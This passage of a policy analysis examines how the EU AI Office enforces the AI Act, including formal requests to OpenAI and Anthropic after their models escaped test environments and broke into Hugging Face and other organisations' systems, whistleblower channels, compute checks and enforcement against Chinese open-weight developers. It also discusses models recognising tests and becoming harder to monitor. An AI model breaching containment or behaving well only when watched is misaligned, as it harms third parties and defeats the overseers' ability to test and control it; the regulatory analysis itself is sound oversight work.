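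The answer helps show how well the dialogue with providers works. If the companies called as soon as they discovered the incidents, the AI Office's informal relationships are valuable, because at the time it had no power to penalise companies for failing to report. In both accounts, though, Brussels heard about the incidents from the companies, and neither Benifei nor the official suggested that the AI Office had discovered anything by itself.

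Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for an initial report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly can report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline.

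The AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or serious damage to property. If a model escapes from a test and someone stops it before it causes such harm, the company may not have to report it as a serious incident. Near misses are among the most useful warnings for a regulator, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. The AI Office can still ask about a near miss, but it first has to suspect that one happened.

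### Whistleblowers, complaints and the planned blueprint

Employees are the most promising source for facts that a company keeps to itself. The Commission launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and board members, can use it to write in any official EU language and attach documents. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox while the person stays anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). If an engineer reports that the company left out a bad test result, the AI Office can therefore ask where to find it and then demand that file.

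Legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026 under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). This protection depends on member states' laws, so it probably helps an employee in Dublin more than one in San Francisco, where many of the people who train and test the models work. Their main safeguard is anonymity, which offers little protection when only a few people have seen a document.

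The complaint channels offer no such anonymity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Companies that build on a model can even complain about a provider's failure to report incidents, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. But they have little way of knowing how much computation the developer used or how it tests an unreleased model.

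Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can report it through the public tool. The tool does not cover the rules for models, but complaints about AI products could help indirectly. If hundreds of people reported that a chatbot had given the same dangerous instructions, the AI Office would have reason to ask whether the chatbot's settings or the underlying model was at fault.

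The Commission is also preparing a blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, due by the end of 2026. It will propose criteria for deciding which European authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers should receive such models, and ways to keep the models secure. It should also encourage developers to announce restricted releases earlier, and set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. These proposals respond directly to the Mythos episode. The blueprint will create no new obligations, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the action plan behind it has no legal force. If developers choose to follow the blueprint, it may spare ENISA another five-month negotiation, but the AI Office's formal powers matter more for its own investigations.

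### Checking what providers declare

The November letter to the European Council that Uuk summarised called for independent checks on what providers declare. Training computation is easier to check than test results, because two independent calculations should give roughly the same answer. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) The AI Office can also estimate the total from the hardware:

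operations ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a provider declares 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^25 operations. On 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, training would take about 87 days. If the data centre's records show that the chips were busy for 170 days, the AI Office should ask about the other 83. The provider may have used them for failed runs and experiments, or it may have left out a later stage of training. The AI Office cannot tell which from the comparison alone. The comparison works best if the records come from an independent cloud company, since a provider with its own data centres controls both sets of figures.

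Checking test results takes more work. Suppose a provider reports that its model completed a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts, but the model succeeds nine times when the AI Office runs the same task 100 times. If the true rate were 2 per cent, nine or more successes would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of 100 attempts. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the provider may not have lied, since the AI Office's testers may have been better at getting the model to complete the task.

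A harder problem for independent testing is that a model may behave differently under observation. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such reports, according to Uuk.

If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, the AI Office would need about 300 test runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in all of those, the AI Office would need about 3,000 runs. If it recognises every test, more runs will not help. The provider's tests would have the same weakness, so an honest company and a competent regulator could agree on a wrong result. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use would then be better evidence than another test.

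### Whether access is useful without expertise

The Commission's powers of access are broad enough that the law is unlikely to be the main limit on what it learns. To use a model's weights, it needs secure computers large enough to run the model, people who know how to draw out its abilities, and others who can judge whether the results are dangerous. It needs both kinds of expertise because an expert on pathogens may not know how to get the best performance from a model, and a good machine-learning engineer may not know which answers would help someone make a weapon.

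A weak evaluation is much more reliable for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If a mediocre team gets a model to write a working attack on a hospital's network, a better team could presumably do so too. But if the mediocre team fails, it has learned little about what a better team could get the model to do. The failure could even do harm, because the provider could cite the AI Office's own failure to find a danger in its defence.

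The Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027, which would let the AI Office and the providers choose a European outside evaluator. Until then, the Office's staff and outside experts can probably check a specific claim, such as whether a safeguard blocks the requests the provider says it blocks. They will find it harder to show that a provider overlooked a danger, because they would have to find the danger first.

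The raw records of a provider's own tests may often be a better starting point for a small office than the model's weights. They show what the model was asked, what it did and how many times the provider ran each test, so an investigator could discover that a reassuring average leaves out the worst runs. The AI Office would not need to run the model, and it could use AI tools to search millions of pages. A provider could still withhold some runs or record only some of its tests, so investigators need experience with this kind of testing to notice what is missing.

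## The first cases: requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has begun with written questions, its mildest formal power. It wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026, and in the autumn it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations. By 6 December the Commission had not fined anyone or opened formal proceedings over those incidents.

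OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, also during tests. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, another incident involving OpenAI's models came to light in early September. The models had targeted a German website.

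| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the first incidents |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over model providers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that more than 30 companies received requests |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
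| By 14 October | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents |
| November | The press reports further questions, and the Commission confirms the requests |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

### The August requests

Press reports date the first requests differently because the letters, the news and the official confirmation came days apart. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the letters to 24 August. On 26 August, Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a spokesman's confirmation that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission repeated this on 1 September.

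The accounts also differ on whether there was one set of requests or two. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv interview with Virkkunen, describes security questions sent to selected developers of the most advanced models and separate copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies. Mätzler describes one set, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In both accounts, only a smaller group had to answer the harder safety questions.

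The AI Office asked how developers protect their models and the buildings that house them, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen added on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

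The question about evaluators' recommendations is a clever one for a small office, because the AI Office can check the company's answer against the external evaluator's own copy of the recommendations. Answers to the copyright questions are also fairly easy to check, since they cover the training summary that each provider must publish. Answers about physical security are harder to verify, because Chapter V gives the Commission no power to inspect a provider's premises.

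The Commission has not named the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied by publication. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This could mean that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already discussing the incidents with the Commission, did not receive the August questions. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, citing the Italian news agency ANSA, reports that the Commission declined to clarify this. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to answer frankly, but it also keeps recipients from losing customers merely because the AI Office is asking questions.

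### What a "simple request" obliges a company to do

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in EU law, including the AI Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but must comply with a formal decision. Under the competition rules, the Commission can still fine a company whose answer to a simple request is incorrect or misleading.

Article 91 makes no such distinction, and a provider that ignores any request under it can face a fine, as Christoph notes. The word "simple" therefore probably does not make the August letters voluntary. A provider that ignored one could still argue that the title had misled it, and that its breach was neither intentional nor negligent. The AI Office could easily address this argument by resending the questions and stating that an answer is compulsory.

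The title may matter more if a company wants to challenge the questions themselves. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, but normally not a letter they are free to ignore. A company would have to argue that an Article 91 request is binding in substance because failure to comply is punishable under Article 101. If the courts agreed, companies could challenge each request in court, though they would normally have to answer it in the meantime.

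The AI Office can examine a model only after the European Commission issues a decision. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, that decision must specify what access the Commission wants, by what technical means and by when. A provider that received one would know that the AI Office had moved beyond routine questions.

### The questions about the incidents

The Commission first dealt with the summer incidents informally. On 31 July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic would report more information and the Commission would see whether to follow up, according to Chee (2026). Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, writes Constantin, relaying a report by Luca Bertuzzi. Bertuzzi's report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), appeared on 14 October and described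 the Commission as investigating both companies.

In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but she did not name any companies. Her list matches the August questions, so it fits the general requests better than those about the incidents, although the press reported the two together.

The AI Office asked about every time the companies' models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed this on 25 November and said that the Scientific Panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office therefore used the Panel to help with an actual case within five months of appointing it.

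The number of rounds of questions is less clear. Bloomberg's sources date the requests to October. According to Uuk's 24 November summary of a report by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked for additional information, including about claims that new models are harder to monitor. The Commission most likely sent a first request by mid-October and a supplementary one after the Panel had contributed, but Henning may have been describing the October questions. If there was a second round, the AI Office had found something missing from the first answers or had learned enough to ask better questions.

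The request for "all instances" covers more than the incidents that the companies had made public. If a company left out a breach and an employee later reported it through the whistleblower tool, the Commission could fine the company for the incomplete answer alone. The request also fits within the limits on what the Commission may compel. The EU courts held in *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission can demand facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but cannot force a company to admit an infringement. The number of times a model escaped is a fact, while asking a company whether its precautions were adequate would come closer to demanding an admission.

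Borak's August report also mentioned a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but the Commission has confirmed sending requests about incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's incident may have been less serious, or the AI Office may have started with the companies that had disclosed the most. If the second explanation is right, developers might conclude that disclosing less is safer.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

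Legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act over the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

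The Act's text largely supports these experts when a model is not yet available to buy or use. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an unreleased model falls outside Chapter V on two grounds. Recital 25, which explains the exemption, extends it to "product-oriented" testing as well as pure science. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.

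However, the exemption ends once the model is on the market, even if its purpose is research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish a model alongside a paper may have to comply with the Act. A company testing a model it already sells has an even weaker claim to the exemption.

It therefore matters which models were involved. MLex calls OpenAI's models unreleased, but The Next Web reports that there were two, "including flagship Sol". Both could be partly right if OpenAI was testing Sol together with an unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) would not obviously protect the test. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a modified version, perhaps with weaker safeguards than the one customers use. This reply is less convincing because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later work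 on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. Anthropic's position also depends on which versions of Claude it was testing.

#### Effects outside the laboratory

Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. That view fits the purpose of the testing exemption, which lawmakers could grant because they expected testing to stay in the laboratory. A company whose server is broken into also suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale.

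The wording gives this view less support. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, and hardly covers an escape. An escape is not a market release either, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and the models did not reach Hugging Face as a product.

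The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 partly supports this view, since it exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. If the models gained access to personal data, for example, the Commission could argue that the second condition was not met. But Article 2(8) contains neither condition, and a recital cannot override an article.

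Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and thinks the Act would need an update if the broad reading proved correct. Judges would take his objection seriously, because they expect companies to be able to understand from a law what they can be fined for.

#### A failure of risk assessment

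Bloomberg's sources suggested a different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Despite the exemption, Article 55 gives this theory some support. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act did not cover anything before release. Under Recital 114, providers should likewise evaluate a model before they first place it on the market and take precautions throughout its life.

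On this theory, the test itself need not be illegal. If Sol was on the market, OpenAI already had a duty to consider whether Sol might escape human control, and the Commission could use the break-in as evidence that OpenAI had done this badly. The theory is weaker for an unreleased model, because its developer does not have the duties of Article 55 until release. If the developer then sold the model without having dealt with the causes of the incident, the Commission could bring a case about the released product. Frontier developers release models quickly, so the exemption may protect a company for only a few months.

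An escape doesn't prove that the risk assessment was negligent, because a careful company can be unlucky. But the assessment should account for how many tests the company runs. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking out in each test, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 tests is 63 per cent. A company that called the overall risk negligible because the risk in each test was small would have made an elementary mistake. To show that a company made this mistake, the AI Office would need its records from before the incident, and the obvious way to get them is to request them.

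The dates are also a problem, because the incidents that the companies disclosed in July happened before the Commission could impose fines, and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it accused a company of an inadequate risk assessment that continued after 2 August. The German incident gives the case a clear link to the EU, and it may also help with the timing if it happened after that date.

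A provider might also refuse to answer questions about an exempt test, arguing that Article 91 only covers information needed to assess compliance with the Act. The Commission could reply that it cannot tell whether a test was exempt until it knows which model was involved and what happened. Both companies have replied to the requests, so no court has had to decide the question.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that the Act is inadequate for frontier models and that the AI Office can at most impose fines, because it cannot restrict models from the European market. *Article 93, EU AI Act* shows that it can restrict them. Scannell may still be right about unreleased models, because a company loses no sales when the Commission restricts a model it was not selling.

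### The pace so far

The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers. It sent formal questions about the incidents some time before 14 October, up to 11 weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. If the Commission opens proceedings in January, that would be five to six months after its powers began and about half a year after the incidents became public.

The August requests are weak evidence of the AI Office's determination. It had a year to prepare them, they accused no one of wrongdoing, and writing to more than 30 companies at once avoided singling out an American developer. The October requests are stronger evidence. Both companies had cooperated voluntarily, and the AI Office could have accepted their documents as a sign of good faith. Instead, it decided that the documents were insufficient and made its questions formal, as the theory of responsive regulation recommends,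 which gave companies reason to doubt that friendly dialogue would continue indefinitely.

The Commission has been more cautious about the next steps. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. This implies that the AI Office had not yet demanded access to their models for an evaluation, although it could have done so without waiting for the replies. The legal uncertainty over unreleased models or a lack of staff could explain this. The statement also does not confirm Bloomberg's claim, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing proceedings. The decision could still be delayed or never be made.

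Four months from the AI Office's first powers to the possible opening of a procedure is quick by legal standards but slow relative to the technology. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before the reported date of the AI Office's requests about what earlier models had done in July. The AI Office has good reason to ask about practices as well as particular incidents, because questions about how a company contains and tests all its models will stay relevant after the earlier models are gone.

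### What each outcome would tell other developers

If the Commission opened proceedings, other developers would learn that it was willing to defend its powers over at least some conduct during testing. What else they learned would depend on the wording of the decision. A case about a released model's risk assessment would warn every provider of a model with systemic risk. If the Commission instead argued that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, developers would have to reconsider how they handle unannounced models, though many would wait for the courts. A case limited to incomplete answers would be easier to win, but developers would learn little from it about how safe their tests must be.

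Because of the Bloomberg report, developers would now be less surprised if the Commission opened proceedings than if it did not. Suppose a developer thinks the Commission is equally likely to be resolute or hesitant. It sees a 95 per cent chance that a resolute Commission would open proceedings by the end of January, and a 60 per cent chance that a hesitant one would. If proceedings open by then, the developer should raise its estimate that the Commission is resolute to about 61 per cent. If they do not, it should lower the estimate to about 11 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the Commission would now lose credibility by doing nothing.

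OpenAI or Anthropic could try to settle by offering binding commitments, before or after the Commission opened proceedings. The company would avoid a fine and a public finding against it, and the Commission would not have to defend its reading of Article 2(8) in court. The Commission might also obtain promises about unreleased models that it could not impose by order.

If the Commission published the settlement, its usefulness to others would depend on how specific it was. If OpenAI promised to have outside experts check its test environments every three months and to report any escape within two days, other developers could adopt the same practices and expect the AI Office to ask for them. If it promised only to "strengthen safety processes", they would learn that a serious incident leads to a few meetings and a press release. Even a good settlement would leave the dispute about Article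 2(8) unresolved, so the next developer could raise it again.

If the Commission closed the matter, the effect on developers would depend on its reasons. If it found that the companies had assessed the risks properly and fixed the faults quickly, careful developers would be reassured that an accident does not automatically lead to punishment. If it concluded that the exemption covered the incidents, developers would know they could run their riskiest tests before release without fear of a fine under the AI Act. They would have a reason to delay releasing a dangerous model while continuing to use it internally, and Lagodinsky's case for amending the Act would become much stronger.

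The Commission could also drop the matter, since it does not need a formal decision to end an inquiry that never went beyond requests for information. Other developers would then not know whether the AI Office, after months of questions, was satisfied with the companies' answers or lacked the staff, legal basis or political support to go further.

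## Chinese developers and models with published weights

The Commission has less leverage over DeepSeek or Moonshot than over OpenAI. Neither Chinese company appears to have significant staff or assets in the EU, so a fine would be hard to collect. Both also publish the weights of their main models, and an order to withdraw a model would not remove the copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

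The Commission can, however, threaten Alibaba in much the same way as Google. Alibaba's turnover was about €125 billion in the year to March 2025, so its maximum fine would be nearly €4 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. It also owns AliExpress, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act, and runs data centres in Frankfurt.

For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer that has since listed in Hong Kong, reported revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024, or about €40 million. The maximum fine would have been more than a third of that, whereas for Alphabet the maximum is 3 per cent of turnover. The actual fine could be lower, because the EU courts would expect it to be proportionate.

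For these companies, the earlier formula should also include the probability that the Commission collects the fine. A €15 million fine with a 20 per cent chance of being imposed after three years is worth about €2.3 million today. If the Commission has only a one-in-four chance of collecting it, that falls to about €560,000.

### When a free download falls under the Act

A free model can still count as placed on the EU market if the company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so it could hardly claim that the downloads were unrelated to its business. A developer that uploads a model to a platform such as Hugging Face remains the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines.

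A developer can stay outside the rules by explicitly excluding use in the EU. Tencent, for example, has released some Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply there. If a German company built such a model into a product for the European market anyway, it would become the provider and would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen. The Commission could fine it for failing to do so.

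The open-source exemption also frees a provider from appointing a representative. To qualify, the provider must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model under its licence, and must not make money from it. Charging for hosted access can count as making money from the model, but selling optional extras alongside a free model does not. A developer that publishes its weights and also sells API access could argue that the API is an optional extra.

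A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, so the threshold of 10^25 operations matters more for these companies than for OpenAI. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 could be a borderline case despite its 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used about 3.2 per cent of its parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 uses the same share, or about 90 billion parameters, training it on the same amount of data would take about 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. It would reach the threshold with about 18.5 trillion tokens. The published files show the number of parameters, but only Moonshot knows how much data it used. The Commission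 could avoid a dispute over training compute by designating K3 on the basis of its capabilities.

### Representatives, the Code and the August requests

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the representative's mandate must allow the AI Office to deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The AI Office therefore has someone in the EU who must answer its letters, but it cannot fine that representative, because Article 101 allows fines only on providers.

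*Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the representative to resign and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. A developer with poor documentation might not want to give an outsider that duty. The price is unlikely to deter anyone, since Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act* lists the service at €420 to €4,752 a year.

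It is hard to establish which Chinese developers have appointed a representative under the AI Act. Prighter, a Vienna firm, displays the logos of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Kling AI among its customers but does not specify which services they buy. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded to DeepSeek, reports that the company appointed Prighter as its GDPR representative in May 2025. That appointment does not cover the AI Act.

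The public training summaries should eventually help, because the European Commission's (2025) template has a field for the representative's name. But *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. American companies were evidently ignoring this duty too, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

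The European Commission's first list of Code of Practice signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, non-signatories are supposed to report to the AI Office how they will comply instead, but those reports are not public.

The Commission has not named the Asian companies that received the August 2026 requests, and they could be Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Mätzler, who founded Prighter, writes that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. Failure to appoint one would make a good first case against a Chinese developer, because the AI Office could prove the breach without testing a model.

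### Kimi K3 after a recall order

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 as the world's largest open-weight model. The Next Web reported that developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. A model that good at programming may also be good at finding security flaws.

The AI Office could download K3's weights and start testing how dangerous the model is at once, whereas ENISA waited five months for Mythos 5. The Office could also remove K3's safeguards to see what a criminal could do with the model. Moonshot's own test records would still be in Beijing, but the Office would need them less than it would for a closed model.

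If its evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could order Moonshot to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But this power, in Article 93, applies only to the provider. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* shows that the Act also places duties on importers and distributors of AI systems, but lists only the provider for models. If a foreign manufacturer of a dangerous toaster ignores the EU, the authorities can act against the importer, but a downloaded model has no importer in this sense.

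| | Would the order bind them? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yes | It could block European users of its own app and API, and delete its official download pages |
| Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face | No | They might remove the files voluntarily or after a notice under the Digital Services Act |
| Cloud companies selling access to K3 | No, unless they had become the provider | Many would probably stop selling it in the EU to avoid legal trouble |
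| App stores | No | They could remove the Kimi app or leave it up |
| European firms building on K3 | No, unless they had become the provider | They could keep using their own copies |

A European firm rarely becomes the provider by adapting a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Training K3 on another billion tokens would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, and the threshold is several thousand times higher.

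The Commission would have a stronger position against the Kimi app than against the weights, because the app is an AI system built on Moonshot's own model. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to an online service if there is no other way to remove a serious risk. The AI Office might be able to use this power against the app, but restricting the app would not affect copies of the model elsewhere.

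K3's size would make a recall more effective than it would be for most open-weight models. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips at 141 gigabytes each. Most people cannot run such a model at home, so they depend on a company that hosts it. If Moonshot, Hugging Face and the main cloud companies all cooperated, ordinary use in Europe would probably fall sharply.

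Attackers with money could still rent servers outside the EU and run the copies they already had. Smaller models derived from K3 would also remain. *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone (Luong, 2026). A recall would therefore work better against law-abiding companies than against the attackers the Commission was worried about.

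The Commission can have a company switch off a closed model to correct a mistake after release. But if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the Commission has to influence the developer before release, and the developers that publish weights include those with the least reason to fear a fine.

### What data protection authorities achieved against DeepSeek

European authorities have already tried to discipline a Chinese AI company, DeepSeek, under the GDPR. Christakis and Raj followed the results for a year after the company released its R1 model in January 2025.

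Italy acted first. On 28 January its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never planned to enter the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that existing users could still log in. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later.

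DeepSeek appears willing to comply when a demand is specific and easy to meet. Two weeks after the ban, it published a privacy policy with a section for European users. It had no EU representative when the Greek authority ordered it to appoint one on 21 May, and it appointed Prighter within a week. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers.

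On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or make the transfers comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner notified Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content. Platforms must consider such a notice but need not remove anything, and both companies left the app in their German stores. Christakis also thinks Berlin relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, because the rules on international transfers do not cover data that a foreign company collects directly from users. A notice based on a formal Commission decision against a model would be harder for Apple and Google to dismiss.

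South Korea's regulator was more successful. DeepSeek suspended downloads there on 15 February 2025 at the regulator's request. Over the next ten weeks, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, introduced age checks and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company. The app then returned to the country's app stores. A year later, European users still had no comparable way to opt out.

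Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's reputation, since it had previously ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also suggest that DeepSeek valued the Korean market more than that of any single European country. DeepSeek may also have been overwhelmed, because it had fewer than 200 employees and was dealing with about a dozen European authorities, none of which could settle the matter for the others. The AI Office can make one agreement for the whole EU, so it could offer DeepSeek something closer to what the Korean regulator offered.

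Removing the app was a weak sanction by itself. In Italy it prevented new downloads but left the website running, and DeepSeek lost little revenue because its chatbot was free. The removal did not affect the published weights. Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release. In April 2026 Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* still described them as among the most used on platforms like Hugging Face, even though many governments had banned their official use.

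DeepSeek's market share stayed low in Europe and North America, which Christakis and Raj attribute partly to regulators. But people there could also choose from several good American chatbots, and DeepSeek did best in countries such as Russia and Cuba, where those were restricted or unavailable. The bans probably made cautious companies avoid DeepSeek, but they did much less to change how DeepSeek behaved.

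### Collecting a fine in China

Under the EU treaties, member states must enforce Commission fines through their ordinary debt-collection procedures. China has no such obligation. Courts do not normally collect penalties for foreign governments, and Chinese courts have no evident reason to make an exception for the AI Office.

The Commission could wait for the company to acquire assets in Europe. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 gives it five years to enforce a fine after the decision becomes final. Each attempt to collect restarts the five years, and the regulation sets no overall time limit. If Moonshot opened an office in Paris in 2031, the French authorities could pursue its bank account there. Depending on national law, they might also be able to seize money that European customers or app stores owed the company. An unpaid fine would therefore have little effect on a developer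 until it wanted to do serious business in Europe.

China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer could cite this law to refuse a request for information. Nuctech, the scanner maker discussed earlier, also relied on Chinese law when it unsuccessfully asked the EU court to suspend the Commission's demand. But Nuctech had European subsidiaries that the Commission could fine. If a developer has none, the Commission may not get the documents even if the court rejects the developer's argument.

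### The charge of unequal treatment

If OpenAI and Moonshot both ignored the same request, the Commission could collect a fine through OpenAI's European business but would probably collect nothing from Moonshot. If that happened repeatedly, in practice only American companies would pay fines, and some evidence would support Washington's complaints of discrimination.

The complaint would be weak in court. A company that broke the law cannot normally escape a fine because another company went unpunished for the same breach. The relevant distinction is also whether a company has European assets, whatever its nationality. The Irish data protection authority fined Chinese-owned TikTok, which has a large office in Dublin, €530 million in 2025 over transfers of data to China. Christakis and Raj argue that Europe's measures against DeepSeek cleared space for American competitors.

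*DeepSeek*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that European officials said DeepSeek's success could encourage others to neglect safety to release similar models quickly. If careful developers pay for testing and a competitor skips it without consequences, the AI Act gives the competitor an advantage.

The Commission could reduce the problem by opening cases against American and Chinese developers for the same breach at the same time, even if it expected to collect fines only from the Americans. It should publish the decisions, because a finding against Moonshot would at least warn European customers. Never opening a case against a Chinese developer because the fine seemed uncollectable would be much harder to defend.

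### What Chinese companies have to lose

Some Chinese developers want customers who care about the law. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from investors at a valuation of $74 billion. A €15 million fine would be trivial beside that sum, but investors paying such a price presumably expect the company to sell widely abroad. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies makes a similar point about the whole Chinese AI industry, which it describes as barely profitable because the strategy of publishing models depends largely on future revenue (BOFIT, 2026).

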